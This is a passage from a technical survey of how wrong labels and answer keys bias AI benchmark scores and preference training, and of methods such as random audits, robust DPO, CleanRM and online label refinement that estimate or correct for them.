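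Medical researchers encounter the same problem in discrepancy analysis, where they compare a new test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only on patients for whom the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says this is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

### Estimating the score from a random audit

An auditor can avoid the bias without checking every question by sampling at random from both the answers that match the key and those that don't. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) give a general method for using a small set of accurate measurements to correct a large set of easily obtained but unreliable ones. For a benchmark, the unreliable measurements are the marks under the existing key, and the accurate ones are the marks after experts have established the right answers.

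Let *f* be a question's old mark and *Y* its corrected mark, each 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The estimate is

corrected score = average of *f* over the benchmark − average of (*f* − *Y*) over the audited questions

Suppose experts audit 200 random questions from the 2,000 in the example and find the following.

| Result of the audit | Questions | *f* − *Y* |
|---|---|---|
| The mark was correct | 189 | 0 |
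| The key marked a right answer wrong | 8 | −1 |
| The key marked a wrong answer right | 3 | +1 |

The average of *f* − *Y* is (3 − 8)/200, or −2.5 per cent, so the corrected score is 82 + 2.5 = 84.5 per cent. The variance of the differences is 11/200 − 0.025² = 0.0544, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is

84.5% ± 1.96 × √(0.0544/200) = 84.5% ± 3.2 points

or 81.3 to 87.7 per cent. This interval is for the score on these 2,000 questions. To estimate how the model would do on similar questions in general, Angelopoulos and colleagues add a second term under the square root, the variance of *f* divided by the number of unaudited questions. That widens the interval to about ±3.7 points.

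Using the 200 audited questions alone would give the same estimate, since the model answered 169 of them correctly, but the interval would be ±5.0 points. The old marks narrow the interval because most of them are right. If corrections changed more than about 13 per cent of the marks in this example, including the old marks would widen it instead. *PPI++* (2023) describes a version of the method that adapts to the quality of the old marks, so that including them doesn't widen the interval.

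An audit of 200 questions is still too small for many purposes. The interval for the corrected score includes the original 82 per cent, so the audit hasn't established that the score should rise. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 410 audited questions, and ±1 point would take about 1,020, half the benchmark. However, the experts' answers from one audit can be used to re-mark every model.

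Auditors can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by sampling suspicious items more heavily, as long as every item could be selected. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, weight each audited item by the inverse of its selection probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased even if the suspicions are wrong. In the example, an auditor could check 100 of the 360 misses and 100 of the 1,640 matches. Each audited miss would then represent 3.6 questions and each audited match 16.4. The interval would be about ±2.4 points, compared with ±3.2 for 200 questions drawn purely at random.

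That interval is only approximate, because lucky matches are rare. The 100 audited matches would contain about two on average, with a 15 per cent chance of containing none. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with job postings that an AI system had labelled. All the bias came from postings the system had wrongly left unflagged, but a random sample of 250 would contain only about 18 of these. The paper recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged postings, and concentrating on the unflagged ones most likely to be wrong.

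For wildlife records from Kenya, Lin and colleagues needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate to within 2 points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method. Both methods let the auditor look at the results after every check and stop once the interval is narrow enough. Stopping that way with an ordinary confidence interval would make it miss the true error rate more often than its stated confidence level implies.

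A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for auditors' mistakes. Larson and Leach had earlier estimated from a sample of 16,000 pages that 8.1 per cent of RVL-CDIP's labels were wrong, not counting pages that fit several categories. The full review found a rate of 9.0 per cent for the same part of the data, and sampling error alone doesn't explain the difference. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category notice inconsistencies that people reading a sample miss.

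### Dropping, correcting or marking as uncertain

An auditor who finds a faulty item can drop it, correct it or mark it as uncertain, and each choice affects what the score measures.

Dropping a faulty item is quick and can't introduce a new false key, but it changes the mix of questions. If Larson and Leach had dropped every faulty page, RVL-CDIP would have lost 31 per cent of its letters but only 1.5 per cent of its résumés. In the example with 2,000 questions, dropping all 120 falsely keyed ones gives a score of 85.6 per cent instead of 84.5, because the model did worse on those questions than on the rest.

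The difference is larger for one of Larson and Leach's classifiers, which combines a page's text with features of its image.

| Test labels | Pages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40,000 | 93.1% |
| Faulty pages dropped | 35,280 | 96.8% |
| Labels corrected where possible, other faulty pages dropped | 36,446 | 94.8% |
| The same, after retraining on corrected labels | 36,446 | 97.1% |

If the 1,166 pages that account for the difference between the second and third rows are the relabelled ones, the classifier got only about a third of them right. It had learned the old labelling mistakes, and dropping the faulty pages hid this. Retraining it on corrected labels fixed most of the problem.

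Correcting an item keeps it in the test, but a correction can be wrong too. One of Zhang's questions asked for a company's "total debt" without saying whether to include leases. He reworded it to cover all debt and lease liabilities, then noticed that "all debt" also included a short-term loan mentioned only in a footnote. The final version lists which balance sheet lines to add up.

Models make such mistakes more often. In an experiment from *BenchMarker*, three language models rewrote TruthfulQA questions to remove wording flaws. According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), the share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97 per cent to between 64 and 68 per cent, but 56 to 68 per cent of the revised questions had new flaws. An automatic detector counted the flaws, so the exact figures are uncertain.

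Some items can't be settled, like those that Zhai and colleagues marked as uncertain. Zhang documented about 95 questions where a capable system disagreed with the key, but he left them unchanged because he couldn't prove the key wrong. A tester can report a range for such a benchmark by scoring the uncertain items as all wrong, then as all right. With 95 uncertain questions out of 1,071, the range would be almost nine percentage points wide, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

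## Training methods meant to tolerate wrong labels

Developers who can't repair a large dataset can instead change how a model learns from it, to try to get the model that correct labels would have produced. A short formula achieves this on average if the errors are random and the developers know how common they are, but it can strengthen systematic errors.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

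Suppose that raters reverse each preference label with probability *f*, whatever the pair contains. Natarajan and colleagues worked out in 2013 how to adjust a training loss for such flips, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan applied the idea to DPO in 2024 under the name robust DPO. The corrected loss on a pair is

((1 − *f*) × loss on the given label − *f* × loss on the flipped label) / (1 − 2*f*)

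Let *L* be the ordinary loss on the right label and *W* the loss on the wrong one. The given label is right with probability 1 − *f* and wrong with probability *f*, so the corrected loss averages

[(1 − *f*)((1 − *f*)*L* − *fW*) + *f*((1 − *f*)*W* − *fL*)] / (1 − 2*f*)

The two terms in *W* cancel, leaving ((1 − *f*)² − *f*²)*L* / (1 − 2*f*). This equals *L* because (1 − *f*)² − *f*² = 1 − 2*f*. On average, the model therefore has the same loss as it would with correct labels.

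For example, suppose *f* is 0.2 and the model gives the better response a probability of 90 per cent. Then *L* is 0.105 and *W* is 2.303. The corrected loss is −0.627 when the label is right and 3.035 when it is wrong. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.627) + 0.2 × 3.035 = 0.105, which equals *L*.

The correction restores the size of the reward gap. In the earlier calculation, flipping 20 per cent of labels reduced the share favouring the better response from 90 to 74 per cent and the learned gap from 2.20 to 1.05. If a share *q* of the given labels favours a response, the corrected loss treats the share as

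(*q* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

which turns 74 per cent back into 90 and the gap back into 2.20. But the better response had the higher score even without the correction.

Theory suggests that ordinary training often tolerates randomly flipped labels. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied DPO and related losses without any correction for wrong labels. They proved that if the preferences are easy to tell apart and the dataset is large enough, the model makes almost no errors until *f* nears one half. The proof covers only early training on two well-separated clusters of examples, but it extends to raters who err more often on close pairs, as long as they still choose the better response more often than not.

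Randomly flipped labels can still do harm in practice. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which flipping a further 10 per cent of labels lowered a model's win rate by up to 30 per cent.

### High flip rates and wrong guesses

The corrected loss is right on average, but it varies more from label to label. Its variance for a given pair is

*f*(1 − *f*)(*W* − *L*)² / (1 − 2*f*)²

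| Flip rate | Variance, as a multiple of (*W* − *L*)² |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.44 |
| 30% | 1.31 |
| 40% | 6.00 |
| 45% | 24.75 |

Estimating the loss with the same precision takes 13.5 times as many labels at a flip rate of 40 per cent as at 20 per cent. At 50 per cent the labels are random, and the formula divides by zero.

The same problem affects how strongly each label changes the model. In ordinary DPO, this strength is between 0 and 1, depending on how closely the model already matches the label. Xu and colleagues point out that robust DPO adds *f*/(1 − 2*f*) to this strength, whichever label the rater gave. The addition is 0.33 at a flip rate of 20 per cent and 2 at 40 per cent, so even a label that the model already matches still changes it strongly.

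Developers rarely know *f*. The table shows what the model learns if the true flip rate is 20 per cent but the developers assume a different figure.

| Assumed flip rate | Inferred share favouring the better response | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110% | Grows without limit |

If the guessed error rate is too low, some of the shrinkage remains. If it is too high, the formula can produce a share below 0% or above 100%, and the model then keeps lowering its loss by widening the gap until training stops.

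Using a single error rate does more harm when the true rate varies between pairs. In the earlier example of confident false answers, raters chose the correct answer 90 per cent of the time on questions they could check and 30 per cent of the time on the rest. Random flips of 15 per cent would have produced the same number of errors overall, so a developer might set *f* to 0.15. On the questions raters can't check, the formula then turns 30 per cent into 21 per cent, and the gap in favour of the false answer grows from 0.85 to 1.30. On the questions they can check, it turns 90 per cent into 107 per cent, so the gap in favour of the correct answer grows without limit.

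This happens because the correction divides the distance between *q* and one half by 1 − 2*f*, which enlarges every majority among the labels, including the wrong ones.

### Transition matrices and suspect pairs

With more than two possible labels, one flip rate isn't enough to describe the errors. A transition matrix gives the probability of each recorded label given each true label, like a confusion matrix in the Dawid-Skene model but for the whole dataset instead of one rater. In 2017, Patrini and colleagues described two ways to use such a matrix. Backward correction multiplies the losses by the inverse of the matrix, which gives the formula above when there are two labels with equal flip rates. Forward correction keeps the loss function unchanged and multiplies the model's predictions by the matrix, which turns them into predictions of the label a rater would give.

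For preference pairs with one flip rate, the forward-corrected loss is

−log((1 − *f*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the labelled choice. Both corrections settle at the same gap when *f* is right, but they treat individual labels very differently. The table gives the strength of a label's push when *f* is 0.2 and the gap is 2.20.

| Loss | Label agrees with the model | Label disagrees |
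|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Backward correction (robust DPO) | 0.43 | 1.23 |
| Forward correction | 0.07 | 0.21 |

With forward correction, a label that contradicts a model's confident prediction has little effect on the model. This makes training more stable, but it relies on the prediction being correct in those cases.

Other methods discount suspect labels without estimating a matrix. Co-teaching, for instance, trains two networks at once, and each picks the examples with the lowest loss for the other to learn from. Scattered errors usually have a high loss. But the model soon learns errors that follow a pattern, which lowers their loss, so these methods miss them, as confident learning does.

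### Estimating a flip rate for each pair

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues replaced the single *f* in the forward-corrected loss with a separate estimate for each pair. A small model predicts the flip probability from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the main model scores them. Training alternates between the two models. If the estimated probability for a pair exceeds one half, training on that pair pushes the main model towards the response that the label marks as worse.

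To test the method, they fed features of this kind into a randomly initialised formula and reversed every label for which it gave a probability above 0.8. They adjusted the formula so that the total reversed matched a chosen number. These errors are systematic in the strictest sense, because a pair's features determine whether its label is wrong.

The clearest results come from the HH_Golden dataset, where the preferred responses are so distinctive that ordinary DPO identifies 98.9 per cent of them with no labels flipped. The second column of the table shows the accuracy of a model that learned every flipped label perfectly.

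| Labels reversed | Model that copies the errors | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 80% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 70% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 60% | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

Ordinary DPO's accuracy on clean test pairs fell by about one percentage point for every percentage point of labels reversed, which indicates that it learned most of the errors. Robust DPO helped when few labels were reversed. With 40 per cent reversed, it did worse than ordinary DPO in three of the four combinations of model and dataset tested, as expected, because its correction enlarges majorities of wrong labels.

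The new method's near-perfect scores depend on favourable conditions. In these tests, the small model received only the length features, not the full formula for reversing labels, but length was one of the factors in that formula. HH_Golden's correct preferences also follow an unusually simple pattern, which the model could learn from the unreversed pairs and use to identify the reversed ones as exceptions. On UltraFeedback, where good and bad responses are harder to distinguish, the method scored 70.8 per cent with 40 per cent of labels reversed, compared with 51.9 per cent for ordinary DPO.

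### Optimal transport and a few clean labels

Pan and colleagues, whose estimate for HH-RLHF appeared earlier, presented another method, SelectiveRM, in May 2026. It trains a reward model on single responses labelled good or bad and uses optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total penalty is as small as possible. One collection pairs the responses with their given labels, and the other pairs them with the model's predicted scores. The penalty for matching two items is larger if the texts differ in meaning or if the label and the score disagree.

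SelectiveRM matches only part of the data, so it can leave out the items that are hardest to match. A label that contradicts the scores of similar responses is hard to match and so has little effect on training. The best share of the data to keep was roughly one minus the error rate, which a developer would have to estimate.

The researchers simulated label errors with a procedure from earlier work on item-dependent noise. They evaluated each model by *R*², the share of the variation in the true labels that its scores explained. *R*² is 1 for perfect scores and 0 for a model that always predicts the average.

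| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Forward correction with one matrix for the whole dataset recovered little. SelectiveRM did much better on HelpSteer, but the gains were smaller when the researchers used the reward models to train policies. One policy's safety score on a standard test of harmful requests, for example, rose from 0.727 to 0.745. The researchers acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail if errors follow the same patterns as correct labels, as they would if raters approved confidently stated fabrications throughout a subject.

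*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) adds a small set of trusted labels. For each response, it estimates the probability that raters reject it if it is good and the probability that they approve it if it is bad. It uses these two error rates to infer the likely true labels from the given ones, and adjusts its estimates until the inferred labels resemble the trusted labels on similar responses. It then trains the reward model with a version of the unbiased loss that uses the two rates. If both rates equal *f* for every response, this loss is the formula at the start of the section.

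The researchers kept 5 per cent of the clean labels and corrupted the rest, flipping each with a probability that depended on the response's score from a model trained on clean data. On HelpSteer, *R*² was −0.187 without any correction, which is worse than always predicting the average. It rose to 0.100 with the unbiased loss and a single error rate, and to 0.343 with separate rates. Letting the rates vary accounted for nearly half of the improvement. On the other two datasets, CleanRM scored 0.483 and 0.803, compared with 0.383 and 0.652 without correction.

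Trusted labels don't guarantee a good result. On HelpSteer, three older methods that use them to estimate or correct for error rates scored between 0.076 and 0.119, while SelectiveRM scored 0.286 in the same test without any. CleanRM needs fairly few trusted labels. On UltraFeedback, with an average flip rate of 20 per cent, its score stayed above 0.47 with one-fifth of its trusted set, or about 1 per cent of the data.

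### Corrected rewards in reinforcement learning

The same algebra works for a checker that makes random mistakes. Let *a* be the rate at which it accepts incorrect responses and *J* Youden's index. The corrected reward is

(reward − *a*) / *J*

On average, a correct response earns *a* + *J* before the correction and exactly one after it, while an incorrect response earns *a* before and zero after.

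Ordinary GRPO cancels this correction because it standardises the rewards within each group, so subtracting a constant from every reward, or dividing every reward by a constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. A corrected version of GRPO therefore has to change something else as well, such as how it standardises the rewards.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues derived corrections for policy training that allow the two kinds of checker error to occur at different rates. According to the summary in *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the corrections modify either the reward or the term it multiplies in the update. Cai and colleagues also estimate the checker's error rate during training by sending some verdicts to a second checker. El Mansouri and colleagues, whose experiments with random reversals are described above, also correct GRPO for flip rates.

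A correction that uses one average *J* can't fix a false key. In the earlier example, *J* averaged 0.84 over the dataset but was −0.6 on the questions with false keys. Dividing every reward by 0.84 makes each one about a fifth larger, including the rewards for repeating the key's mistakes. This is consistent with Zhu and Kang's finding that corrected GRPO didn't help with labels that were actually wrong.

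### Five kinds of checker error

In September 2026 Hu and colleagues compared their method with a reward correction under five patterns of checker error. Their method accepts each proposed update, discards it, or sends it to a second checker. They used questions with known answers to set the thresholds for these decisions, aiming for no more than 8 per cent of the applied updates to push the policy the wrong way. They argue that limiting the size of updates, for example by clipping, can't replace this filtering because shrinking an update doesn't correct its direction.

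They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, on GSM8K.

| Pattern of checker errors | Accuracy with corrected rewards | Applied updates that were harmful | Accuracy with selected updates | Applied updates that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for both kinds of error | 72.4% | 8.4% | 74.2% | 6.8% |
| Mostly accepting incorrect responses | 71.8% | 10.3% | 73.8% | 7.4% |
| Mostly rejecting correct responses | 72.0% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 6.5% |
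| Rate depends on confidence | 71.6% | 9.7% | 73.6% | 7.6% |
| Two checkers make correlated errors | 71.3% | 10.9% | 72.9% | 7.9% |

Both methods had their lowest accuracy and most harmful updates when the two checkers' errors were correlated, as expected from the results for panels of similar language models.

The accuracy differences are too small to support much more than that. Hu and colleagues report three training runs and no margins of error for the separate patterns. They also don't give the accuracy of uncorrected training under each pattern, so readers can't tell how much either method improved on it. In their main experiment, accuracy was 70.5 per cent with uncorrected training, 72.4 with corrected rewards and 74.1 with selected updates. An older version of their method scores 73.3 per cent in one table and 74.1 in another under what seem to be the same settings, and that 0.8-point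 gap is nearly as large as some of the differences at issue.

### Replacing keys during training

Yang and colleagues, who compared false keys that the policy could and couldn't produce, also proposed a remedy in April 2026. Their method, online label refinement, replaces a suspect key with the policy's own most common answer. After the first few passes through the data, it makes the replacement if two conditions hold:

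- the share of responses giving the most common answer has been rising from pass to pass
- that answer is also the one that has most often been the most common in earlier passes

The table shows how many points the method added to the average score on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with ordinary GRPO trained on the same faulty answer keys.

| Keys replaced with false ones | Gain when the policy never produces the false key | Gain when it sometimes does |
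|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 3.4 |

All ten gains are positive, but they follow no clear pattern, so chance probably accounts for part of them. When 50 per cent of the keys were false, more than 90 per cent of the answers the method selected were correct. When 90 per cent were false and the false keys were answers the policy could produce, refinement only returned the model to about its starting performance.

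Methods borrowed from image classification did poorly. Keeping only the questions with the lowest loss lowered the score by 17.4 points when half of the keys were false answers that the policy could produce. In GRPO, a low loss often means that all the responses got the same reward, so the question provides no training signal. Adding a penalty for overconfidence raised the score by 1.1 points. On three tests outside mathematics, ignoring the real keys and using the policy's most common answer as the key for every question scored 57.7 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent for refinement.

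The method depends on the policy's most common answer becoming the correct one. Yang and colleagues' false keys were mostly mistakes unrelated to one another, and training on the questions with correct keys helped the policy overcome them. If the policy already favors straight-line depreciation, it may give the straight-line answer more and more consistently. That answer would meet both conditions, so refinement would keep the false keys and overwrite the correct ones.

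### Whether trusted labels are necessary

These studies added their own errors to labels that they treated as correct, so none of them shows how well a method works on known human mistakes. Image researchers have a better test in CIFAR-10N, for which crowd workers relabelled the CIFAR-10 photographs, because the workers' mistakes can be identified from the original labels. The closest equivalent among these studies is a run in which Xu and colleagues added no flips to UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model and presumably contain some errors. Their method agreed with 73.1 per cent of the test labels, compared with 68.2 per cent for ordinary DPO, but an AI judge rated the two models' responses about equally good. The higher agreement may partly reflect the labelling model's habits.

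No method can be sure of detecting a systematic error without trusted labels because, as with a bias that all judges share, different truths can produce exactly the same labels. On the questions that raters can't check, 30 per cent of labels favour the hesitant answer. This could mean that the hesitant answer is always correct and raters are wrong 70 per cent of the time, or that the confident answer is always correct and they are wrong 30 per cent of the time. Any method that uses only the responses and the labels receives the same data in both cases, so it learns the same preference, which is wrong in one of them.

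The formula that CleanRM inverts shows the same thing. If η is the probability that a response is truly good, μ the chance that raters reject a good response and ν the chance that they approve a bad one, the share of approving labels is

(1 − μ − ν)η + ν

The formula has three unknowns, but the labels give only one number for each kind of response. Collecting more labels makes that number more precise but does not separate the three unknowns. Pan and colleagues therefore describe the error rates as generally impossible to identify from noisy labels alone.

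Methods that use no trusted labels rely on assumptions instead. SelectiveRM assumes that similar responses mostly have correct labels, and online refinement assumes that the policy's consensus is right. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to suppress biases towards length and style by making the reward depend on a small number of factors. This works only if true quality is among the factors the model keeps. Each assumption may hold for a particular dataset, but researchers can't use the untrusted labels to confirm it.

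A small number of trusted labels can show whether raters are usually wrong on questions they can't check, if the labels cover enough of those questions. Suppose that experts establish the answers to 100 random questions, about 20 of which ordinary raters can't check. If raters are right on such questions 30 per cent of the time, they have only a 5 per cent chance of being right on ten or more of the 20. The experts would need more time or better evidence than the raters had, or their labels would repeat the raters' mistakes.

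The training method must also be able to use what the experts find. CleanRM's guarantee requires μ + ν to be less than one for every response, so raters must be more likely to approve a response if it is good than if it is bad. Raters who are wrong 70 per cent of the time break this condition, since μ + ν is then 1.4. For questions where raters are wrong this often, developers would do better to reverse the labels, replace them or leave the questions out.

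The table lists the main methods with the noise on which researchers tested them.

| Method | Main assumption | Noise tested | Result | Trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | One known flip rate | Flips determined by features of the pair, 40% of labels | Worse than ordinary DPO in three of four accuracy comparisons | None, but needs the flip rate |
| Forward correction with a transition matrix | Error rate depends only on the true label | Simulated item-dependent flips | *R*² on HelpSteer from 0.087 to 0.116 | None |
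| Separate flip rate for each pair, Xu and colleagues | Simple features predict the flips | Flips determined by features of the pair, 40% of labels | Accuracy on UltraFeedback from 51.9% to 70.8% | None |
| SelectiveRM | Labels on similar responses are mostly right | Simulated item-dependent flips | *R*² on HelpSteer from 0.087 to 0.308 | None |
| CleanRM | Raters do better than chance on every response | Simulated item-dependent flips | *R*² on HelpSteer from −0.187 to 0.343 | 5% of the data |
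| Corrected rewards, tested by Hu and colleagues | Known checker error rates | Five patterns, including correlated errors | Accuracy of 71.3% to 72.4%; gain under each pattern unknown | Calibration questions |
| Selected updates, Hu and colleagues | Calibration questions resemble the training questions | The same five patterns | Accuracy of 72.9% to 74.2%; gain under each pattern unknown | Calibration questions |
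| Online label refinement, Yang and colleagues | The policy's most common answer becomes correct | Simulated false keys, 10% to 90% | Average gain of 3.6 to 3.9 points in mathematics | None |
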